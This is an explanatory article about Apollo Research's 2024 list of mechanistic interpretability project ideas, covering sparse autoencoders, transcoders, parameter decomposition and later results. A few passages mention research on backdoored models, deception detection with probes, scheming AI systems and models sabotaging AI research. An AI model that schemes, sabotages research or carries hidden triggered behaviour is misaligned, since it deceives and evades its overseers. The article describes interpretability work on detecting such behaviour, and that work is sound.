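# Apollo Research's 2024 list of 45+ mechanistic interpretability project ideas

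## What is the list, and what must a reader know to follow it?

*A List of 45+ Mech Interp Project Ideas* is a July 2024 post in which the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, described research projects it had thought of but could not all carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how the internal parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. Developers design only the training process, which sets the numbers inside the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that result.

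Lee Sharkey posted the list on 18 July 2024 on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked discussion sites for AI safety research, according to the LessWrong tag page *Apollo Research (org)*. Five people are named beside the ideas: Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Nicholas "Nix" Goldowsky-Dill and Stefan Heimersheim. *List of lists of project ideas in AI Safety*, an undated index of similar posts, credits all five as authors.

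The Apollo team gave two reasons for publishing the list. They had just finished a few projects and, while brainstorming what to do next, had come up with more ideas than they could pursue. Also, the best-known earlier list, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, was over a year and a half old. The team wrote that it had been very useful to people entering the field, but that some researchers no longer considered many of its problems to be at the frontier.

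The team also cautions that some projects are precisely scoped and others are vague. The entry on Mamba, an alternative to the usual design of language models, is one line long, while the entry on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, specifies the dimensions of the arrays inside the proposed tool. Not every team member considers every project a high priority, though more than one person usually supports each. The categories are for convenience, and some projects span several.

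The post contains 46 ideas under seven headings, and exactly half of them concern sparse dictionary learning, a family of methods explained below.

| Heading | Ideas | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse dictionary learning | 23, of which 5 on transcoders | Build a public benchmark for the tools |
| Applied interpretability | 9 | Describe every feature of AlexNet |
| Intrinsic interpretability (networks built to be interpretable) | 3 | Convert trained models into forms that are easier to read |
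| Understanding features by other means | 1 | Search directly for directions that a language model finds easy to label |
| Theoretical foundations | 6 | Estimate how sparsely features activate without trusting the current tools |
| Meta-research and philosophy | 3 | Work out what "feature" ought to mean |
| Engineering | 1 | Make a better dataset of simple children's stories for training tiny models |

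Sharkey's name is next to 19 ideas, Bushnaq's 14, Goldowsky-Dill's six, Braun's five and Heimersheim's three. Sharkey and Goldowsky-Dill share one. All six theoretical ideas are Bushnaq's. Seven of the nine applied ideas are Sharkey's, as are all the ideas under intrinsic interpretability.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In a transformer, the standard design, that list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at one token's position. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. Activations are the numbers the model computes in these layers for a given input. In GPT-2 small, an old model that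 researchers still use for interpretability experiments, the residual stream holds 768 activations per token.

Sharkey and colleagues recount how researchers found that individual neurons, the single units in a layer, respond to several kinds of input rather than just one, a property known as polysemanticity. Researchers therefore turned from neurons to features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents, and most researchers take it to be a direction in activation space.

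The exact meaning of "feature" is in dispute. In *StefanHex's Shortform*, a thread of brief notes, Heimersheim imagines a model trained on text that excludes Wikipedia. A researcher who analyses its activations on text that includes Wikipedia may find a direction for Wikipedia's citation style. Heimersheim would not count that as a feature of the model, because nothing in its training would have led it to develop a direction for that style. One of his three ideas on the list is to check features against the model's weights, to show that they belong to the model and not only to the data.

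Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons: a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A StefanHex note on another subject uses an arrangement small enough to check by hand, with three features in two dimensions:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

The three directions point 120 degrees apart. The first coordinate is 1 when feature one is active and −0.5 when either of the others is, so a neuron that carried this coordinate would respond to all three. The features also interfere with each other. Since v₁ + v₂ = −v₃, an input with features one and two active has the same representation as an input on which feature three has a strength of −1. The scheme works only while few features are active at once, which is why the word "sparse" appears so often in the list.

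Heimersheim distinguishes representation in superposition, where a network stores more concepts than its space has dimensions, from computation in superposition, where it computes more functions than it has non-linear units. Recalling facts is plausibly an example of computation in superposition. GPT-2 has learned far too many things about people called Michael to write them all into the activations for the token "Michael". To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", it has to combine "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport", and there are too many such combinations for each to have its own neuron.

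Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* questions superposition by reexamining neurons that looked polysemantic and finding a single meaning in each. For example, a neuron thought to respond to both cars and dogs may respond to V shapes. Heimersheim finds the essay valuable but still thinks superposition is more likely than not. He argues that language models seem to perform more independent computations than they have neurons, and that some of the contrary experiments compress a layer to ten neurons, where superposition would hardly be expected to appear. The second objection seems strong to me only against the compression experiments, since it doesn't address the reinterpreted neurons.

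### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse dictionary learning tries to undo superposition by describing each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The idea is older than language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace it through decades of work on sparse coding and report that by mid-2024 it had been applied to models with billions of parameters. This helps explain why it fills half of the Apollo list.

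The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds an activation from a few active units called latents. Write x for the activation. An encoder with weights E and offsets b computes the latents f, and a decoder with weights D and offsets c turns them back into an approximation x̂:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one latent. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make this loss small, on average over many activations:

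loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every active latent. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error.

In this example, the three directions above are both the columns of D and the rows of E, the offsets are zero, and λ is 0.1. If feature two is active with strength 2, then x = (−1, 1.732). Multiplying by E gives (−1, 2, −1), and ReLU turns this into f = (0, 2, 0). The decoder returns 2v₂, which equals x, so the error is zero and the penalty is 0.2. One active latent with a clear meaning now represents the two numbers in x, which looked like a mixture.

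If features one and two are both active with strength 1, then x = (0.5, 0.866). The latents are (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the reconstruction is half of x and the squared error is 0.25. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this case but make the previous one wrong. Real SAEs have far more latents and dimensions to work with. The ones Heimersheim examined for Pythia-70M, a small language model, had about 4,000 or 16,000 latents for activations of 512 numbers.

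Several of the list's ideas follow from details of these equations. The penalty pushes latents slightly below their correct values. In the single-feature case, a strength of 1.95 gives a lower loss than the correct 2. Using a simple sum as the penalty corresponds to assuming that feature strengths follow a Laplace distribution, so Bushnaq proposed deriving a better penalty from the distribution they should follow. A top-k SAE avoids this problem by keeping only the k largest latents. Latents also cannot go below zero, so a feature with two opposite senses would need two latents. Braun suggested looking for such opposing pairs in language models.

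Two more terms recur in the list. An end-to-end SAE is trained to preserve the network's final output, not only the activation at one layer. The team had published work on this variant that May. Feature splitting occurs when researchers train a larger SAE and one latent splits into several narrower ones. In an example from the AI company Anthropic, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose splits into one for "the" in topology and abstract algebra, another for "the" in complex analysis, and others.

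### Transcoders and circuits

A transcoder has the same encoder, decoder and penalty as an SAE but a different target. It receives the input x of a layer, usually an MLP, and learns to predict that layer's output y:

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ), where ŷ = Df + c

An SAE describes what the network represents at one point, while a transcoder replaces a step of the computation. Transcoders are therefore useful for finding circuits, which are sets of connected parts that carry out some behaviour. One much-studied circuit handles sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary".

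Suppose a transcoder latent in an early layer has strength 2, and the direction it writes in has a dot product of 0.8 with the direction that a latent in a later layer reads from. If we ignore attention and the rescaling between layers, the early latent contributes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 to the later one. The 0.8 depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. Chains of such contributions make up a candidate circuit. Goldowsky-Dill wanted people to trace these chains on random text and report how much of the effect passes through the error terms, which are the parts of each layer's output that the transcoder fails to predict.

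### Earlier and later lists

Nanda's list, by contrast, is a sequence of posts for people new to the field. It gives a motivation, practical tips and resources for each category of problems. Nanda graded the problems from A, which would take a beginner with some preparation a few days to two weeks, to D, an ambitious idea that still needs scoping. A spreadsheet by Jay Bailey let people record what they were working on and find collaborators. The Apollo list has no grades, time estimates or register of work in progress, but it names a person to contact about each idea.

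Nanda took the criticism of the older list, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cheerfully, commenting under the Apollo post that it was "SO out of date". Another reader suggested putting a warning on it. By 19 July, the day after the Apollo post, the older list opened with a notice that Nanda no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems, partly because it did not discuss SAEs.

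Nanda's next set of suggestions, *MATS Applications* (February 2025), accompanied a call for applicants to MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. It describes broad areas, including models that produce a long chain of thought before answering. Heimersheim posted short, medium-sized and larger ideas in the StefanHex thread and invited comments. One short idea is to test how much of the structure in activations ordinary clustering can explain. A larger one is to make a small model sparse from end to end, which returns to a project he had put on the Apollo list.

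*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is a review by 29 authors, including Nanda and four of the five people behind the Apollo list (all but Braun). It appeared in January 2025 and later in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Apollo Research compiled the review on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a research funder. It covers methods, applications, and social and policy questions, and argues that the field should prioritize certain directions. Unlike the Apollo list, which ties each idea to a person, the review is a synthesis that need not match any one author's views.

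The survey by Barez and colleagues, published in November 2026, has a comparable chapter on open problems. The chapter's headings are questions for the whole field, such as when mechanistic understanding is necessary and whether methods carry over to networks other than transformers. A newcomer looking for something to do next week would get more from the survey's code notebooks, which reproduce key findings from the methods it covers.

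## What research plan produced the ideas, and why did its authors change course?

Most ideas on the list fit *Sparsify* (Sharkey, 2024), a research plan published three months earlier. *Sparsify* set out five objectives for two or more years of work, with SAEs as the main tool. The list does not mention the plan, so the evidence for a connection is their overlap and Sharkey's involvement in both.

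### Accuracy against length

Sharkey starts from the idea that any explanation of a network should be accurate and short, but has to trade one against the other. A printout of every weight, for example, is perfectly accurate but far too long to be useful. The same trade-off applies both to the mathematical description, which splits the network into parts such as neurons or directions, and to the semantic description, which says in words what each part does.

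Earlier methods each failed at least one requirement. Polysemantic neurons need long descriptions in words. Polytopes, the regions within which a network acts as a simple linear function, are so numerous that even listing them takes too long. SAEs looked better because their reconstruction error favors accurate descriptions and their sparsity penalty favors short ones. Sharkey admitted having no formal reason to expect sparse descriptions to be easy to put into words, but they appeared to be, and researchers vaguely assumed that the data contained sparse features.

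Sharkey also wanted researchers to map a network before forming hypotheses about it. He thought the study that found the Mary-and-John circuit was solid work, but its authors had chosen the task themselves, and the network's computation may not be divided that way. Goldowsky-Dill's proposal to trace circuits on random text fits this preference.

### The five objectives

The first objective was to improve SAEs by benchmarking them, fixing their known faults, making them more efficient to train and finding a way to apply them to attention. Sharkey considered the work on attention essential because the second objective depended on it.

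That second objective was to "decompile" networks. Researchers would train SAEs at every layer, then train transcoders to predict each layer's latents from the previous layer's. The result would be a second network that computes entirely in features. Sharkey hoped developers would one day publish a decompiled version alongside each large model, so that auditors and regulators would have a standard object to test.

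Even a decompiled network might have too many parts to read, so the third objective was to group features from different layers into circuits, perhaps by training a further SAE on the transcoders' latents. The fourth, "deep description", was to automate the labelling of features. A program would describe each feature by the earlier features that cause it and then by the later features it affects, repeating the cycle to refine the labels. Sharkey modelled this on an older study of an image network, which found that neurons excited by curves in one orientation were also inhibited by curves in the opposite orientation. Looking only at the images that excite such a neuron would miss the inhibition.

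The last objective was to apply this work to safety. Evaluators could search inside a model for combinations of features that lead to deception, or predict dangerous capabilities that tests had not yet revealed.

| Objective | Planned period, from April 2024 | Ideas on the list that would serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Better SAEs | 0 to 12 months | Braun's public benchmark; Bushnaq's sparsity penalties; Sharkey's SAEs that run only part of the encoder on each input |
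| Decompiled networks | 2 to 18 months | Heimersheim's small model, traced from first layer to last; Bushnaq's transcoders, trained together with a penalty on their interactions |
| Abstraction above them | 3 to 24 months | Goldowsky-Dill's circuit tracing; Sharkey's search for structure in feature splitting |
| Deep description | From 6 months, open-ended | Sharkey's full account of AlexNet; Bushnaq's repeated labelling by a language model |
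| Evaluations and other uses | From 6 months, open-ended | Sharkey's test of whether SAEs can reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off |

The last row has few ideas, and none of the 23 ideas about dictionary learning in the first row is devoted to attention. Bushnaq's six theoretical ideas are mostly outside the plan. They belong to a second line of work at Apollo, on the loss landscape, or how a network's error changes as its weights change.

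### Objections to the plan

One commenter under Sharkey's post bet that mild changes to SAEs would not let researchers write short, human-readable explanations that recover more than 75% of the training compute of a model's components. To measure this, researchers replace part of a model with what the explanation predicts, see how much worse the model performs, and then estimate how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same level. If the original took 100 units of compute to train and the patched model performs like one trained with 40, the explanation recovers 40%.

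A result from the same year suggests how high that bar was. When researchers inserted a top-k SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4, its loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, even before anyone had tried to describe the latents in words. The commenter still called ambitious interpretability a decent bet, with perhaps a 5% chance of full success before AI greatly speeds up the research. But the commenter worried that many people thought the field was further along than its results showed.

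Sharkey replied that SAEs might well not be the final answer but were the best tool available for this purpose, and that science often advances with imperfect tools. Another comment was about the size of a full explanation, which might be close to the size of the network. For a 10-terabyte model, that is about ten million books as long as *Moby-Dick*, or 100,000 if human concepts compress it a hundredfold. Sharkey suggested that AI systems could do most of the work, and that some uses need only a small part of the full explanation. Auditing a model for deception, for example, might require explaining only 0.0001% of the network.

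Another commenter questioned whether SAEs shorten anything. They use few latents on each input, but they have more parts than the network they describe. With 16,000 latents for the 768 activations in GPT-2 small, the decoder alone would have about 12.3 million numbers, compared with 4.7 million weights in one of the model's MLPs. A large enough dictionary could give every input its own latent, which would be as sparse as possible without explaining anything.

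Sharkey answered that the description should cover the network together with its behaviour on a dataset. The description grows with each new input if every input has its own latent, but if latents recur, a new input may need only parts that researchers have already described. The commenter then asked what counts as a part, when a part is active, and how the list of active parts is compressed. Sharkey also wanted a formal answer but did not feel well placed to supply one, so the plan's central quantity remained undefined.

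### The two projects behind the list

The two projects the team had just finished both addressed the same weakness in ordinary SAEs: training penalizes errors of the same size equally, even when one affects the model's output much more than another. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers, a and b, and the model's final output is 0.1a + 10b. An error of 1 shifts the output by 0.1 if it is in a, but by 10 if it is in b.

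Braun, Jordan Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and Sharkey responded with end-to-end SAEs, which are penalised in training for errors in later layers and in the final output. Sharkey reported that fewer latents could then explain the same amount of the network's behaviour.

The other project, the Local Interaction Basis (LIB), changed the coordinates instead. It rotates and rescales the activations so that the variance along each axis is proportional to that axis's importance for the final output. In the example, a becomes 0.1a and b becomes 10b, so errors of the same size in either one now affect the output equally.

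LIB did not work well in practice. Reviewing its first year, Apollo Research (2024) called the empirical results mainly negative, though the team still thought the theory useful. Apollo blamed the results on moving to large models before it was sure enough of the method on toy ones, and on trying to invent a whole framework and a technique to go with it in about nine months. Attempting so much at once made it hard to check the pieces separately, and the team waited longer than expected to learn whether the project was working. For its first six months, Apollo had also kept its interpretability research private for fear of speeding up AI capabilities, and the lack of outside feedback did more harm than it had expected.

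The list includes a follow-up to each project. Bushnaq suggested converting activations to the interaction basis before training an ordinary SAE on them. He also pointed to a mismatch in end-to-end SAEs, whose error term depends on the final output while their sparsity penalty still depends on the size of activations. A feature that is often present but seldom used adds a lot to the penalty and reduces the error only slightly, so the SAE tends to leave it out. Apollo Research described a remedy that applies the penalty to attributions, which estimate how much each latent affects the output by multiplying its activation by a gradient.

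### From activations to weights

The team turned to a method that is not among the list's 46 ideas. According to Apollo Research's *18-month update*, dated 13 December 2024, the team had spent the previous six months on a way to split a network's weights directly, so that work began at about the time the list came out.

Apollo Research said it changed course because recent studies had exposed practical and theoretical limits of sparse dictionary learning, and because finding a feature does not explain how the network's weights compute it. This time the team stayed with toy models built to test its choices of method and worked to challenge its own theoretical assumptions, apparently having learned from LIB.

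In January 2025, researchers at Apollo published a fuller theoretical case. They argued that studying each layer's activations in isolation tends to reveal features of the activations, which summarise patterns in the data. The aim is instead to find features of the model, which it uses in its computations. Heimersheim's example of Wikipedia's citation style illustrates the difference.

In another of their examples, a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. An SAE with four latents will learn one for each kind of object, because then only one latent is active at a time, whereas separate latents for colour and shape would require two. This sparser description is wrong because the model's later layers read colour and shape separately.

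An SAE can also make the opposite error. If five features of one kind and five of another are active together, representing them separately takes ten active latents, while representing their combinations takes 25. A well-tuned SAE will therefore learn the separate latents even if the model uses the combinations. The activations of that layer alone can't show which set the model uses.

Suppose, as a third example, that ten neurons together approximate x². Their activations have ten dimensions, but the next step uses only one, the combination that yields x². The other nine are by-products of using several neurons to build the curve. Nothing about training an SAE on these activations leads it to pick out the direction that matters, and the latents it does find may look meaningful because they are active on inputs related to the task.

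A commenter replied that such errors matter less than they seem. The commenter argued that knowing a model represents red squares is useful even if the model treats "red" and "square" separately, and that a researcher can recover the effect of "red" by adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle". The Apollo side answered that the same argument would justify using raw neurons, which represent the activations with no error, and that the whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out the model's features from what happens downstream. The commenter responded that nobody can read concepts off raw neurons, whereas good SAE latents would at least show which concepts are present.

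That reply is persuasive for someone who only wants to monitor a model for a known concept, but less persuasive for someone who wants to edit the model or predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs, because both tasks depend on how the model computes. The Apollo researchers agreed that they had no conclusive argument.

They also regarded transcoders and end-to-end SAEs as steps in the right direction, since both draw on more than one layer, but doubted that the standard versions would handle all their examples. Olah (2025) raised a related concern in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, that a transcoder may reproduce a layer's outputs by a different mechanism, just as two sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list.

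### How parameter decomposition works

The approach that the team adopted is parameter decomposition. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe its latest form. It begins by writing each weight matrix W in the network as a sum:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ + Δ

Each part P is a rank-one matrix, which reads the activations along one direction and writes its result along one direction. Δ is whatever the parts don't cover, and training keeps it small. There can be more parts than the original matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

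An auxiliary network then estimates how much each part matters at each token. This "causal importance", g, ranges from 0 for a part the model does not need to 1 for a part it needs. A penalty pushes these values down, so that as few parts as possible count as important on each input.

To check the estimates, the method multiplies each part by a mask, m, which can take any value from g to 1:

W′ = m₁P₁ + m₂P₂ + … + mₙPₙ (leaving Δ aside)

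The model runs with W′ in place of W, and the training loss rises if its predictions change. Training therefore keeps the important parts but can shrink or remove the others.

A matrix that doubles the first of two numbers and triples the second can be split into a doubling part and a tripling part. On the input (1, 0), the output is (2, 0) no matter how much of the tripling part remains, so the tripling part has importance 0 and the doubling part has importance 1. On (1, 1), the output depends on both parts.

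Every permitted combination of masks has to preserve the output because parts can cancel each other out. If one part adds 5 to some quantity and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does. Braun and colleagues would count both as important. A weaker test that removed all the supposedly unimportant parts at once could miss them.

Declaring the whole network a single part would also trivially satisfy these conditions, but the rank-one restriction rules that out. The method further penalizes parts that are important too often, which encourages it to break up any part that does several unrelated jobs.

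### Three versions

The first published version was Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Each of its parts was a full set of weights as large as the network, so a hundred parts took a hundred times the memory. APD used attributions to decide which parts mattered, but the attributions were brittle, and training was difficult and sensitive to its settings.

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) followed in June 2025. It introduced the rank-one parts and the auxiliary network, and tested the parts with random masks. (The "Sparse Parameter Decomposition" in Apollo's December 2024 update has the same initials but refers to the earlier work.) Researchers applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 small, but not to a full language model.

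Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), published in May 2026, adds a search for the masks that do the most damage, which is a harder test than random masks. Suppose 100 parts have an importance of 0, and half of them add 0.1 to some quantity while the other half subtract 0.1. With random masks, these contributions mostly cancel out, and the total typically shifts by about 0.3. An adversary that keeps the positive parts and removes the negative ones shifts it by 5. VPD also introduces a penalty on parts that are important too often.

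Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, roughly half the size of GPT-2 small. The method split 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 parts, or some 400 per matrix, according to Goodfire's *Paper Summary*. Many of the parts activate in recognisable semantic or grammatical contexts.

VPD reached a better balance between sparsity and faithful output than transcoders did under standard training objectives. Its parts were about as easy to interpret and showed less feature splitting. This directly addresses one complaint against dictionary learning, though VPD's own developers made the comparison, and only on one small model.

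VPD also handles attention, the component that Sharkey had called essential in the 2024 plan. Transformers divide attention among several "heads", and a single computation may be spread over more than one. Braun and colleagues found parts that span heads and work together, including a pair that directs attention to the previous token.

They then used the parts to edit the model. One part recognises the eyes of emoticons such as ":)" and "=(". The researchers rewrote it by hand, without any training, to output the letter "o", and the model began to complete every emoticon as a shocked face. Goodfire reports that the edit's side effects were about as small as those of fine-tuning, the usual way to change a model's behaviour, but fine-tuning still performed better.

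The researchers can also draw a graph of the parts involved in a single prediction. For example, after "the princess lost", the model prefers "her crown" to "his crown". One path in the graph carries a signal for femaleness from "princess", and another starts from the verb "lost" and raises the probability of pronouns such as "her". These graphs only roughly approximate how strongly the parts interact.

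Training with this method requires balancing five loss terms, and Braun and colleagues say they are not confident their choices are the best ones. They cannot test every combination of masks, so failing to find a damaging combination does not prove that none exists. Goodfire expects the method to need further changes before it works on larger models.

Starting from the weights does not remove the dependence on data either. A part's importance always depends on the input, and researchers still label parts by looking at the text that activates them. A commenter had already argued in the January 2025 debate that no one can tell from a classifier's weights whether it is safe without knowing what the two categories it separates are.

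### Where the authors went

In January 2025, the review by Sharkey and colleagues still gave Apollo as the affiliation of the four list authors who took part in it. By May 2026, Sharkey and Braun had moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company, and continued the work on weights there. Goodfire published the VPD paper, which Bushnaq co-authored but Goldowsky-Dill and Heimersheim did not.

Apollo Research had always been mainly an evaluation organisation, concerned with AI systems that might scheme (pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate). In December 2024, it planned to prioritise testing whether models could sabotage AI research inside the companies that build them. Its interpretability team was also trying to detect deception by using simple probes on a model's activations. Early results suggested that probes could serve as one layer of defence but were too unreliable to use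 alone. Apollo still hoped to become a centre for interpretability methods outside the leading AI companies, and was looking for a large funder.

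## What became of the ideas about sparse autoencoders and transcoders?

The list's authors mostly stopped working on SAEs, but many other researchers continued. Sharkey co-wrote one of the studies below, and Bushnaq co-wrote another. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, replied to the list directly. The other results come from separate work on the same questions.

### Opposing pairs, initialisation and shuffling

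Braun had asked whether SAEs trained on language models learn opposing pairs of latents to make up for latents being unable to go negative. The team had already seen such pairs when it trained SAEs on dense clouds of random points.

The obvious test is to compute the cosine similarity between latents, which is −1 for exactly opposite directions. In a comment under the Apollo Research post, Gao reported results for a top-k SAE with about 256,000 latents, trained on GPT-4. Only 286 latents (0.1%) had a cosine similarity below −0.9 with another latent, and 1,314 (0.5%) had one below −0.7.

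Opposing pairs are rare overall but common among latents that are active unusually often. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens in SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2. Most of those active on more than 30% had a nearly opposite partner. To test whether the training procedure produced these frequent latents, they removed the directions the latents cover from Gemma's activations and trained a new SAE, which had very few frequent latents. Some of the pairs have a recognisable function, such as tracking how uncertain the model is about the next token.

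Dorrell (2026) worked out in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* when an ideal SAE should use a pair of opposing latents. When a quantity varies along a single line and the sparsity penalty is very small, the best offset is the median of the data. Take ten inputs with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. With the offset at 0, one latent can represent them all, and its activity adds up to 28. With the offset at 2, there are values on both sides, so the SAE needs two opposing latents, but their total activity is only 22. If more than half of the values were 0, the median would be 0 and one latent would be enough.

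Braun also asked how much it helps to initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent at first reads from the direction it writes to. Gao answered that it helps "tremendously" because it prevents dead latents, which stop activating during training. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) had found that up to 90% of latents were dead without precautions. They combined this initialisation with an extra loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. In an SAE with 16 million latents, this left only 7% dead. Braun had also asked about transcoders, but these experiments did not cover them.

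The comments did not settle Braun's question about shuffling. Researchers usually shuffle activations so each training batch mixes tokens from many texts, but end-to-end SAEs have to pass whole passages through the later layers. Gao was confident that unshuffled training would eventually reach the same result if well tuned, but expected it to be much less efficient.

Another commenter doubted that, because Gao and colleagues had used batches of 131,072 tokens and passages of 64 tokens, so even an unshuffled batch would contain 2,048 passages. Gao was still 80% sure that training on unshuffled batches would be substantially less efficient, because tokens from the same passage carry overlapping information. In the extreme case, if all 64 tokens in each passage were identical, the batch would provide only as much information as 2,048 tokens but take as much compute as 131,072. The commenter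 conceded that the overlap might be larger than they had assumed and might grow with the size of the model. Gao cited only preliminary experiments and intuition, and nobody in the thread posted a direct comparison.

### Penalties as assumptions about features

Bushnaq's idea for better sparsity penalties relies on a standard argument from sparse coding. Suppose each activation x is the decoder's output plus Gaussian noise, with variance σ² in every coordinate. Suppose also that the latents are independent and that each has the probability density p. The most probable latents for a given x are then the ones that minimise

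‖x − x̂‖² − 2σ²(log p(f₁) + … + log p(fₙ))

This has the same form as the SAE loss, with the negative log of the density in place of the penalty. If the loss adds a penalty of λs(a) for a latent of strength a, the implied density is proportional to e^(−βs(a)), where β = λ/(2σ²).

| Penalty s(a) | Implied density, up to a constant | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| \|a\| | e^(−β\|a\|) | Laplace |
| log(1 + a²) | (1 + a²)^(−β) | Cauchy, if β = 1 |
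| log(1 + \|a\|) | (1 + \|a\|)^(−β) | Lomax (for a ≥ 0), if β > 1 |

A commenter had asked about the penalty in the last row. It corresponds to a distribution of feature strengths only if the total area under (1 + a)^(−β) from zero upwards is finite. That area is 1/(β − 1) if β is above 1 and infinite otherwise. With λ = 0.1, β is above 1 only if the noise variance is below 0.05. It is still possible to train an SAE with a β of 1 or less, but the penalty then has no matching distribution.

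The logarithm also reduces the shrinkage that affects ordinary SAEs, because its slope flattens as the latent grows. When λ is 0.1, the simple sum shrinks a feature with a true strength of 2 to 1.95, while the logarithm shrinks it to about 1.98.

The commenter also asked whether the argument works for features that exclude each other, and suggested multiplying the terms (1 + |a|) together. A reply pointed out that without independence the penalty is no longer a sum of separate terms. For example, the product for two latents a and b is 1 + |a| + |b| + |ab|. The last term increases the penalty when both are active, which is desirable for features that rarely occur together.

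Bushnaq's underlying question, how feature strengths are really distributed, is still largely open. In 2026, Dorrell described the distributional assumptions of SAEs as relatively under-explored.

### Transcoders

Goldowsky-Dill wanted people to release good transcoders and build tools for tracing effects through them, with a web interface if possible. He suggested working with Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents. All of this now exists in some form. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders for the open Gemma 3 models, and Anthropic's open-source circuit-tracing tools have a web interface on Neuronpedia.

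Bushnaq's proposal was to add a linear bypass to transcoders. If a layer performs a simple linear transformation alongside its other work, an ordinary transcoder has to spend latents on it for every input. A bypass S would handle that part without incurring the sparsity penalty:

ŷ = Df + c + Sx

Researchers have since built the proposed transcoder with a bypass, called a "skip transcoder". *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports that the bypass improved reconstruction without lowering interpretability scores. On average, both kinds of transcoder scored higher on interpretability than SAEs. Plain transcoders sometimes reconstructed less accurately than SAEs, and the bypass fixed that.

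A commenter asked why an MLP would compute anything linear, since later layers could absorb a linear step into their own weights. The success of skip transcoders doesn't quite answer this, because their linear bypass can also approximate a curve. For example, between x = 1 and x = 1.2, the line 2.2x − 1.2 stays within 0.01 of x².

Goldowsky-Dill and Sharkey also asked whether superposition can be spread over several layers, and what that would mean. A commenter doubted that the question was well posed and asked what a positive result would look like. The reply described a toy network that takes, for example, 100 yes-or-no inputs and computes the logical AND of every pair. It computes these 4,950 results with only 100 neurons, which is possible if few inputs are active at once. The neurons could be divided among the layers so that no single MLP holds any of the results. An SAE trained just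 before the last MLP would then find only half-finished computations. In a real model, the most convincing evidence would be a circuit that researchers cannot locate in any one MLP.

Anthropic has since developed tools that work across layers. A crosscoder learns one set of latents for several layers at once. In January 2025, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues published Anthropic's training recipe for SAEs and crosscoders as a starting point for outside groups, though they had not tested every choice in it. Also that year, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced circuit tracing, which uses transcoders whose latents read from one layer and can write to every later one. These tools can represent a feature that several layers build up together, but their success doesn't prove that cross-layer superposition occurs, since the layers might only be strengthening a feature that one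 of them had already computed.

### Feature splitting and geometry

Goldowsky-Dill suggested two possible explanations for feature splitting. A larger SAE might be dividing one continuous feature into finer pieces, or it might be separating a fixed number of closely related features that a smaller SAE had combined. One commenter thought there was no real difference between the two, since computers store even continuous quantities in discrete steps.

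Sharkey asked whether the splits themselves have structure. For instance, if a latent for mathematics and a latent for physics each split off a version about topology, the difference that makes the new latent about topology might be the same in both cases. He suggested training another SAE on the latents' directions to find out.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, including Sharkey, did much the same thing in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They took the 49,152 latent directions of an SAE for GPT-2 small and trained a "meta-SAE" to rebuild each one from a dictionary of 2,304 directions. It used about four of these per latent on average. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with E.

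The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the matching latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these breakdowns leave a lot out.

Leask and colleagues also moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, which meant the smaller SAE had been missing something. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", and an SAE with 768 had nothing similar. Other latents duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. No size of SAE in the study gave a complete set of basic features, because smaller SAEs missed some and larger ones contained compounds like the Einstein latent. This helps answer Heimersheim's question about whether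 the specialised latents in large SAEs are true features or composites, since many seem to be composites.

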